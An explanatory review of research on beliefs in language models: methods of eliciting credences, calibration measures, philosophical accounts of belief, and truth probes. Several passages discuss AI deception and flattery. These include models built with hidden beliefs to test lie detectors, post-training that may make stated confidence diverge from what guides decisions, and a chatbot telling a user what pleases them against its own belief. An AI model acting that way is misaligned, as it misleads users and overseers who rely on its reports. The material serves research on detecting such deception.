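# Stable beliefs, calibration and higher-order beliefs in AI systems

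## Language models, probabilities and the ways to elicit a belief

A large language model is a computer system that predicts text. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and people ask them factual questions, such as what a clause in a contract means, whether a symptom is serious, or who is likely to win an election. Researchers who study belief in AI systems ask whether a model holds anything like an opinion about the world. They also ask whether that opinion stays the same when the question is reworded, whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and whether new evidence changes the opinion by the right amount. Some of the research concerns a model's beliefs about beliefs, both its own and other people's.

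What a model believes, and how confidently, matters to anyone who relies on it. A doctor will treat a model's suggested diagnosis of pneumonia differently if the model is 20% confident than if it is 90% confident. Detecting a model's lies also requires some way to find out what it believes, because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false.

### How a model turns text into probabilities

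A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. If it draws "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. When a setting called temperature is zero, the program always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures, less probable tokens come up more often.

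A neural network turns the input into the output, and its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. As text passes through the network, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. The network computes the final probabilities from the last layer's activations.

Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the right token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. When users asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on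 pairs of responses of which a judge preferred one, and then on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. This last stage also produces reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. After post-training, the model's probabilities no longer estimate what a writer on the web would put next. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that they also tend to become a worse guide to whether an answer is right.

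A model's context is the text it conditions on, which consists of the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's own output so far. The weights stay fixed during a conversation. If a user mentions a blood test, the result affects later answers only because it is in the context, and a new conversation starts without it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore distinguish a model, meaning a particular set of weights, from an instance, meaning the model together with particular text in its context. Experimenters can ask a model the same question a thousand times, each time in a fresh context, so that no earlier answer affects a later one.

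### Propositions, credences and beliefs about beliefs

A model might be asked whether a 61-year-old woman with diabetes and high blood pressure has chronic kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder put similar questions to nine models, using the records of 500 people from a US health survey. "She has chronic kidney disease" is a proposition, a claim that is either true or false. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in this proposition thinks the disease is a real possibility but less likely than not.

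A higher-order belief is a belief about a belief. A language model might believe that its own credence in a claim is about 0.3, or that a doctor thinks a patient is healthy. The belief about the doctor can be correct even if the patient is ill.

The probability the model computes for "Yes" as the next token may be high because the disease is likely, because of how the question is phrased, or because assistants tend to agree with people. Neither this probability nor anything else described so far is a credence. Getting a credence from text takes a further procedure, which researchers call elicitation, and five forms of it recur in the literature.

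### Five ways to ask about one patient

The figures for the patient in what follows are invented, to show how each method works.

*Token probability* uses numbers that the model already computes. The experimenter writes "Does the patient have chronic kidney disease? A. Yes. B. No." and looks up the next-token probabilities of the two letters. Suppose the model puts 0.36 on A, 0.54 on B and the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Dividing A's probability by the total for the two letters gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.40. The method assumes that only the model's view of the disease affects the balance between the letters, which is a strong assumption. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them, from the bare question to the longer prompt that had produced the answers. The answers' mean score (the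 geometric mean of their tokens' probabilities) rose from 0.149 to 0.732.

Token probabilities can also be hard to use in practice. Companies often do not release them for their best models. And once a reasoning model has reasoned its way to an answer, the probability of that answer can be close to 1 even if the reasoning raised doubts. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround, which is to cut off the written reasoning at 90% of its length and ask for the answer there. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a cut at 95% for two sets of questions. The measured probability then also depends on where the reasoning is cut.

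*Verbalized confidence* requires access only to the model's output. The experimenter asks how likely it is that the patient has the disease and reads the number in the reply, say 30%. The experimenter assumes that this number reflects whatever governs the model's other answers, and isn't just the kind of number people usually write in such a sentence. Models do favour multiples of five, as Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) observed in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. Confidence expressed in words is even less precise. When Terranova and colleagues asked people to mark the lowest and highest probability that a hedged answer conveyed, the two marks were more than 20 percentage points apart on average in each of seven languages.

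A language model's apparent confidence depends a good deal on the format of the request, at least in small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models, none above 7 billion weights, for their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The two measures had a correlation of only 0.13. They also let the models answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. A model with credence *p* in its answer has an expected score of *p* − 2(1 − *p*) if it answers, so passing makes sense only when *p* is below two thirds. Yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they gave a confidence of 90 or more.

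*Agreement among repeated samples* replaces the reported number with a count. The experimenter asks the question ten times at a temperature above zero and takes the share of replies that are "Yes". This assumes that the randomness of the draws mirrors uncertainty about the patient. If the model replies with a single letter at a temperature of 1, the count approximates the token probability, and about four replies in ten will be "Yes". If it reasons first, it may conclude every time that the disease is less likely than not and answer "No" all ten times, giving an estimate of 0%. But "No" is the better answer whether the credence is 0.30 or 0.03, so the count can't distinguish between them. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) also tried asking the model once how many times out of ten it would call the claim true, which is again a verbal report.

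A *probe* is a small classifier that the experimenter trains on the model's activations for many statements known to be true or false. The experimenter then applies it to the activations for "The patient has chronic kidney disease", where it might return 0.55. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, liken the procedure to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim. The procedure assumes that the classifier has learned to detect something the model itself uses as a mark of truth, and not some other feature that happened to separate the training examples. A probe also brings outside information into what should be a reading of the model, because the experimenter supplies the labels. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*.

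The last method uses *choices and bets*. The experimenter offers the model a bet that gains *r* points if the patient has the disease and loses one point if she does not. With a credence of *p*, the expected gain is *pr* − (1 − *p*), which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that refuses the bet at 4 points and takes it at 9 has acted on a credence between 10% and 20%. A more clinical instruction, that missing a case is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, gives the same thresholds.

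This reasoning assumes that the model wants points and is indifferent to risk. Economists can make the first assumption plausible for people by paying them real money. A language model cannot be paid, and Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that it would care about money even if it could be.

So we have 40%, 30%, 0%, 55% and something between 10% and 20% from one model about one patient. Estimates from real data can disagree as much. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 660 hospital patients, 11% of whom had congestive heart failure according to doctors who reviewed the charts. The percentages that Llama3-70B stated differed from the observed frequency of heart failure by 77 percentage points on average. Its token probabilities were off by 25 points, and a classifier on its activations by 7. Across the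 models and diagnoses in the study, the token probabilities hardly varied with the patient, staying between 0.323 and 0.337. The classifier had an unfair advantage because it was trained on the diagnoses. Its success shows that the activations carry information about heart failure, but not what the model believed.

Llama3-70B is an old model. In the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, stated probabilities and decisions matched much more closely. Their comparison included only these two kinds of output, not token probabilities or probes.

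### Bayes' rule, the Brier score and AUROC

Suppose the patient takes a test and the result is positive. How far should a credence of 30% move? Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the test comes back positive for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, the ratio is 4. A credence of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 12 to 7, which is a credence of 12/19, or about 63%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients like this one, 24 of the 30 with the disease test positive, and so do 14 of the 70 without it. So 24 of the 38 positive results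 come from people with the disease.

Bayes' rule makes it possible to check whether a model's credences are consistent with each other without knowing whether the claim in question is true. Atwell and colleagues ask a model for its credence in a claim before it sees the evidence, for the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and for its credence after it sees the evidence. They then compare the final credence with the one Bayes' rule gives from the other answers.

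The Brier score is one of two common ways to score a set of credences once the outcomes are known. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, with the outcome coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster minimizes their expected score by reporting the credence they actually hold. Someone whose credence is 0.3 expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 0.3, 0.25 from reporting 0.5 and 0.30 from reporting 0. Economists use this property to elicit honest forecasts by tying people's payment to the score.

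The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative one. If two ill patients get 0.6 and 0.3, and two healthy ones get 0.4 and 0.1, the ill patient has the higher number in three of the four possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every number keeps the order the same, so the AUROC stays at 0.75, but the Brier score changes. In the hospital data of Gao and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.499 for token probabilities and 0.509 for stated percentages, no better than chance. In studies of confidence, the positive cases are usually right answers and the negative ones wrong answers, so the AUROC measures how well confidence separates the two.

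### No record to check against

Both scores measure how well a stated probability matches what happened, not how well it matches the model's belief. If the model gives the patient a 30% chance of being ill and she turns out to be ill, it gets the same bad score whether 30% was a faithful report of a poor belief or a distorted report of a better one. Yamin and colleagues insist on this distinction, noting that a decision maker can sincerely hold a mistaken belief and that post-training could push a model to state probabilities that differ from the ones guiding its decisions. Testing the elicitation method itself would require an independent record of what the model believed at the time, and no such record exists.

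Human beliefs can't be observed either, and asking about them may shape them. Economists usually judge elicitation methods by how well the reported beliefs predict what people later do. But they can at least assume that people prefer more money to less.

The gap has slowed work on detecting lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that testing a detector requires examples reliably labelled as honest or deceptive. Those labels depend on what the model believes, which they say is difficult to establish and may have no determinate answer in current models. For example, a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that many earlier test models did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. To supply better examples, they built 13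 models with hidden beliefs and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Even so, they conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Their verification is also a form of elicitation, because it relies on text that the model wrote.

Some researchers work with elicited numbers without settling whether they are beliefs. Atwell and colleagues treat the numbers as behavioural commitments and make no claim about inner states. Smolin and Wilder treat the belief as a hidden quantity, estimate it from a model's responses to some of 16 prompts about the same case, and test whether the estimate predicts the responses to the rest. If it does, a single number summarizes much of the model's behaviour on that case. They accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the number is a belief.

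## What would make a state of a language model a belief, and whose belief it would be

A sceptic who accepts all of Smolin and Wilder's results but denies that their number is a belief must be relying on some account of what a belief is. Philosophers developed the main accounts with people and animals in mind, and these don't all lead to the same conclusion about language models.

### Interpretationism, representationalism and dispositionalism

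Suppose a coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands on a computer, looks for a setting in one file, doesn't find it and opens the next file. An observer could have predicted that step by assuming that the agent wanted to find the setting and believed it was somewhere else. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that having beliefs consists in being predictable in this way. Smolin and Wilder quote a version from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system, whatever its internal workings, has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

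On this account, an interpreter has to attribute beliefs and desires together. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may believe it won't rain, or may enjoy getting wet. An interpreter therefore needs some assumption about what a chatbot wants. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes Goldstein and Lederman's proposal that chatbots want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also pursue whatever goals the prompt sets. If a chatbot wants to be honest and writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the simplest interpretation is that it believes this.

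DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism ascribes mental states to AI systems too freely. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns away from a wall also acts as if it believed something was there. Chalmers (2025) avoids the dispute in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* by using the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a believer, whether or not it also has a real belief.

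For representationalists such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, a belief that it is raining is an internal state that represents rain and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that language models clearly have internal states that represent things. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes on its activations to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that such states guide action steadily enough to count as beliefs. They expect representationalists to find out sooner than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect every activation in a model. Friedman and Duede (2026), however, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic)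 Needs Behavior*, consider attempts to match internal features to categories like belief too fragile unless behaviour anchors them.

According to dispositionalists, to believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be disposed to go there when making tea, to say "yes" if someone asks, to conclude that there is no need to buy more, and perhaps to feel surprise at an empty shelf. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls an account wide if it includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as surprise, and narrow if it leaves them out. A language model could satisfy a narrow account. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a wide one, which requires a believer to fit the typical profile of dispositions closely enough. A model that says and infers all the right things but feels nothing would fit only part of that profile, so there might be no plain yes-or-no answer to whether it has the belief.

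A chatbot whose answers reverse when the question is reworded is a problem for all of these accounts. No single set of beliefs predicts what it will say, no internal state seems to steer it consistently, and its dispositions form no recognizable pattern. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires.

### The argument from next-token training

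Some sceptics think the way developers train language models already rules out belief. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
2. The most likely next token often belongs to a false sentence, as in a horoscope.
3. A system has reason to track only what its training rewards.
4. So a language model has no reason to track the truth.
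5. Beliefs are states that track the truth, so a language model has no beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein quote a well-known 2022 argument by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan that a bare-bones model doesn't "really" know anything, because at a fundamental level it only predicts sequences.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject step 3. What a process selects for doesn't determine how the resulting system achieves it. Natural selection favours organisms that leave descendants, whether or not their beliefs are true, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a model predicting the next line of a physics textbook will similarly do better if it represents some physics. Step 1 is also false of today's assistants, since part of their post-training rewards correct answers to maths problems.

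The reply shows only that a model might track the truth, which is all Herrmann and Levinstein claim. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board just by predicting moves, so this can happen. But Othello transcripts are reliable records of games, while text from the web includes horoscopes, propaganda and honest mistakes, which a model also has to predict. An internal state that represents what a certain kind of writer would say might be as useful for prediction as one that represents what is true, and the two would usually agree on settled facts.

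*Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even minds with beliefs have other states that represent things, and that beliefs differ from these in having truth as their standard of correctness. A false belief is defective, but a prediction that a horoscope will promise romance on Tuesday is fine as long as the horoscope does promise it, even if no romance happens. A representationalist therefore has to find a state that is defective when it is false, and finding information about the world in a model's activations isn't enough to show that.

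Shanahan's worry was partly about the word "believes", which people ordinarily use for agents that live in the world and can check their opinions against it. He worried that using the word for a bare language model encourages users to misjudge what the system can do. He thinks it fits better when developers build the model into a larger system that uses tools or takes in images.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue without such caution that language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein, who check models against existing theories of belief, contrast their method with this more direct argument, which starts from the fact that models answer questions and make suggestions. According to the argument, answering a question takes knowledge, and whoever knows something believes it. The fact that a system predicts tokens doesn't refute this, just as the fact that brains are made of neurons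 doesn't refute human belief. *Are language models rational?* finds the step from knowledge to belief too simple to be persuasive, because someone who doubts that a model believes Paris is the capital of France will also doubt that it knows this.

### Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed a standard for judging whether a particular internal state, such as a pattern of activations that a probe classifies as "true" or "false", counts as a belief. In 2024 they saw little prospect of finding stable beliefs from behaviour alone, because models did no long-term planning and had few ways to act. Coding agents have since made behaviour much more informative. The standard has four criteria, and the more fully a state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Each criterion rules out some states that meet the other three.

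*Accuracy* requires the state to be right about matters on which the model ought to be right, such as well-known facts in its training data. A model might be trained on a forged encyclopedia in which Napoleon won at Waterloo and everything else fits that story. Even if an internal state marked the forged history as true, consistently and in every subject, and the model relied on that state for all its answers, the state would fail on accuracy. This is awkward, since a child brought up on the same encyclopedia would surely have beliefs, though false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that philosophers might prefer to ask whether the state is reasonable given the evidence. They choose accuracy because it is easier to test, and because true beliefs, unlike reasonable but false ones, would help explain why models perform so well.

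*Coherence* requires the state to obey logic or the laws of probability, to cover combinations of sentences, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without a change of meaning. A state that marks both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" as true fails this requirement, even if it is right about simple sentences on every subject and guides the model's answers. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that other researchers had trained to detect what a model treats as true. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% on negated sentences.

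*Uniformity* means that the same state, read in the same way, marks truth in every subject. A model might instead use one pattern of activations for truths about cities and an unrelated one for truths about numbers, and each pattern could be accurate, coherent and in use within its own subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense. But a researcher who had found the pattern for cities couldn't use it to discover what the model believed about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and it depends more than their other requirements on what the researcher needs.

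Finally, the model has to use the state. A probe might find a pattern that separates true sentences from false ones in every subject, including negated ones, even though nothing later in the network depends on it. To check, researchers can alter the activations and see whether the output changes. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a user is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter pushes the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state. Other cases are harder to interpret, because what a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. True beliefs would be as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them.

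Even a state that passed every available test might not be a belief. Researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where the true statements are nearly the same as the ones that are easy to verify online or that most Westerners accept. A state that tracked either of those properties instead of truth could look just like a belief. It would differ from one on disputed questions, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly right, which are among the questions where people would most like to know what a model believes.

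### Weights, instance or persona

A person's beliefs belong to that person, but it is less obvious what would hold a language model's beliefs, because the same weights can generate replies in thousands of conversations at once.

An argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, counts against attributing beliefs to the weights, though they are a natural candidate because they store what the model learned in training. Helton holds that anyone who believes a claim ought to give it up when they meet strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. Fixed weights can't respond to evidence, so on these premises they have no beliefs, whereas an instance can take in a user's correction.

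Chalmers also rejects the weights as the believer, partly because the same model behaves so differently from one context to another that no single set of beliefs fits it. He rejects the hardware too, since a provider may run one step of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may process many conversations in parallel. He concludes that users are talking to a virtual entity tied to the conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares this entity to an Amazon shopping cart, which is real and lasting even though no single machine contains it. Chalmers thinks the same individual continues even if the provider switches from a standard model to a reasoning model halfway through, and he calls this individual a thread.

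Beckmann and Butlin think switching models during a conversation brings in a new mind, because more than text connects one step of the conversation to the next. As a model writes, it draws on stored results of its earlier computations. In Llama 3 70B, predicting a token after 100 earlier ones involves 64,000 such links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 positions). Some of these links carry something like plans. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude wrote the first word of the line. A different model that took over partway through would receive the words written so far but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". It would also have to form its own version of any belief the first model had not put into words.

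Beliefs might also belong to a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, with whom users then interact. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for a stable character that recurs and has broadly coherent beliefs and values. They describe two views on which personas are the believers. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active within a conversation. On the model-persona view, a single mind includes all the stretches of conversation in which a given model adopts the same persona.

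To see how a persona persists, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored activations from the model's own turns by about 15% towards the Assistant. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original activations and a "language model" all ten times with the edited ones. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the persona depends on more than the transcript. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) objects to treating a persona as a separate mind, because finding a way to control a trait is not the same as finding the boundaries of a mind. Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain, is usually thought to have remained the same person. He kept his memories, and a new persona likewise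 has access to everything earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin concede that the comparison has some force.

### One model, two answers

Suppose a chatbot tells one user that vitamin C does not prevent colds and another that it does. Whether anyone has contradictory beliefs depends on who the believer is and why the answers differ.

The second user may have pasted in a convincing report of a new trial. If instances are the believers, this is no odder than two doctors disagreeing because they have read different journals. If the weights are the believer, they seem to believe both claims or neither. The model-persona view implies that one mind believes both, since the Assistant is active in each conversation. Beckmann and Butlin accept this result and compare it to a person who believes different things at different times because of different experiences. The comparison is imperfect,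 because a person who changes their mind can usually remember the earlier view, while neither instance has access to the other.

Now suppose that the second user offered no evidence and only asked, "Vitamin C prevents colds, right?" Treating the instances as separate believers still removes the contradiction, but if every change of wording produces a new believer with new opinions, knowing what one instance believes doesn't help predict the next. Goldstein and Lederman's interpretationism counts against dividing a system so finely. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest another explanation, that the model had the same belief in both conversations and said something else in the second to please the user. A representationalist would compare the activations, and would call the second answer flattery if the state that marks truth was the same both times, or a change of view if it had flipped. Andrew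 Lampinen and colleagues report such flips in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). Information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, though the changes affected what the conversation was about and mostly spared general knowledge.

Or the second user may have asked the chatbot to play a vitamin salesman. Beckmann and Butlin treat most roles as shallower than personas, so a model can play a role without believing everything it says in that role. They cite work from 2026 in which models played historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. Those representations changed more when fine-tuning on a narrow task had made a model broadly malicious. So the Assistant playing a salesman probably still believes that vitamin C doesn't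 prevent colds, while a model that has taken on a new persona may have different beliefs.

*The Artificial Self* argues that the model, the instance and the persona are all coherent places to draw the boundary of an AI's self. The choice affects how to interpret experiments. For example, researchers might ask a model the same question in a thousand fresh contexts and get 700 answers of "yes" and 300 of "no". These answers show one inconsistent believer if beliefs belong to the weights or to a persona, but disagreement among a thousand believers if they belong to instances.

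## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computers can record its activations. If the model has beliefs, researchers might be able to read them from these activations without relying on what it writes. This would be most useful if the model had a reason to mislead. The usual tool is a truth probe, which is a probe trained to tell true statements from false ones.

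### Building a truth probe

The experimenter starts with statements that people have labelled, such as "The city of Mâcon is located in France" (true) and "The city of Dharān is located in Ecuador" (false). The model processes each statement, and the experimenter records its activations at one layer and one token, typically a list of several thousand numbers. Most researchers choose the last token because chatbots process text from left to right, so only the activations at the final word or the full stop can reflect the whole sentence.

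An algorithm then fits a linear classifier to these lists. It multiplies each activation *h* by a weight θ and adds up the results:

score = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + θₙhₙ + b

The algorithm adjusts the weights and the constant *b* until true statements score higher than false ones, and a standard formula converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers often call a truth direction. A more complicated classifier might separate the statements better, but it might also compute the answers from information about cities and countries in the activations, in which case its success would reveal less about the model.

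Finally, the experimenter tests the probe on statements left out of the training. The best layer isn't known in advance, so experimenters commonly train one probe per layer and keep the one that does best on held-out statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe from 2024 that classified 94% of test statements correctly from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a model with 32 layers. In later layers, the information was either gone or no longer easy for a linear classifier to separate. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore still have computed the right one in an earlier layer.

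### Burns and colleagues' search without labels

Training a probe with labels requires questions that people can already answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe without labels. It writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with the answer "No", so that exactly one version is true.

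The experimenter records the model's activations for both versions. From each "Yes" version the experimenter subtracts the average over all "Yes" versions, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting which word comes last. The probe then gives a probability *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and a probability *p*⁻ that the "No" version is true. Training looks for the weights that minimize this loss, averaged over all the questions:

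loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by returning 0.5 every time, so the loss has a second term, the square of the smaller probability, which gives that probe a loss of 0.25. The second term wouldn't work alone, because a probe could make it zero by returning 0 for both versions, but the first term would then be 1. A probe that returns 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13.

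Training cannot determine which end of the direction stands for truth, because swapping every "true" for "false" leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, so their reported accuracy could not fall below 50%.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one label, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. UnifiedQA's activations therefore seemed to contain correct answers that the model did not give. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since the models behaved much the same when the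 questions at the start had right answers. Burns and colleagues did not test a model that was actively lying.

### Negation, and what else a probe might find

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both kinds of probe and found the failures on negated sentences mentioned earlier. The labelled kind came from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had trained probes on statements about five topics, such as animals and companies, and found that they did well on a sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on LLaMA 30B, an open model, and got similarly good results. But when they changed sentences like "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of their six probes did worse than chance on the negated sentences. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would do this, because it would give each negated sentence the same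 label as the original.

The probes still did poorly on negated science facts after training that included other negated sentences. The researchers had added 550 negated statements about companies to the training set, along with the un-negated versions of the science facts.

Contrast-consistent search also did poorly on negation, even though negation is built into its loss. On pairs of simple sentences and their negations, the probes achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% was the lowest possible score. Some of the more complicated probes had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation, even though the experimenters had subtracted the averages to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies a related weakness. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, and the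 method then assumes that the next most prominent difference is between true and false, when it could be something else.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that better engineering wouldn't be enough. Suppose a probe detects what most people believe. For "Are cats mammals?" it returns 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", so its loss is zero. Its loss is also zero on a question most people get wrong, where it returns 1 for the wrong answer and 0 for the right one. Many other properties are also consistent under negation, so this consistency can't distinguish them from truth. Labels help only where truth and popular belief differ in the training data, which they rarely do on settled questions.

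The numbers from such a probe are not credences either, because training pushes them towards extremes whatever the model's degree of belief. If a model's credence in a claim were 0.6, a probe that returned 0.6 for the claim and 0.4 for its negation would have a loss of 0.16, but returning 0.99 and 0.01 would cut the loss to 0.0001. A labelled probe has a subtler version of the problem. It is trained to give accurate probabilities, but the model was not, so the probe may be turning the model's information into better probabilities than the model itself ever uses.

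These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and the outright failure on negation no longer holds in general. Lennart Bürger and colleagues, whose probe achieved the 94% on Llama-3-8B, trained it on both affirmative and negated statements and fitted a separate direction for whether a sentence is negated. Scale also seems to matter, since a researcher who trained probes on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights reported in a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise* that the probes carried over to new kinds of statement better in the larger models. However, the argument about correlates of truth doesn't depend on the model's age.

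### A third class for "neither"

A probe with only two classes has to label every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The statement is false, but a model with no information about Bissau would have no belief about it, so labelling it "false" in the training set would teach the probe what the experimenter knows rather than what the model believes. They also point out that a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is unsure or that the probe is unable to read it.

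Their own probe classifies statements as true, false or "neither". For the "neither" examples, they made up names that no model could have learned anything about, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". They trained a classifier for each class to separate its statements from all others, then combined the three scores into probabilities.

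The probe also examines every token instead of only the last. In "Boston is in the US.", the model might encode the claim's truth at "US" without carrying that information forward to the full stop. Training first selects the tokens that best separate one class from the others, from those after the point where the claim becomes definite, and then repeats on the selected tokens. Finally, conformal prediction turns the scores into a set of possible labels that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A set with two labels indicates uncertainty. The guarantee applies to labels assigned by people, so it doesn't ensure that the probe matches the model's own view where that differs from the labels.

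Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared this probe with earlier ones on 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They adapted the earlier two-class probes to also output "neither". Even so, the earlier probes often classified the nonsense statements confidently as true or false, and they did worse on topics outside their training. The new probe did better on both the nonsense statements and the unfamiliar topics.

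The directions for "true" and "false" were also not opposites. Their effective rank averaged 1.93, where 1 would mean that both lie on a single line and 2 is the maximum. So moving a statement's activations away from "true" is not the same as moving them towards "false", and any method that reads both from one scale misses part of what the model represents.

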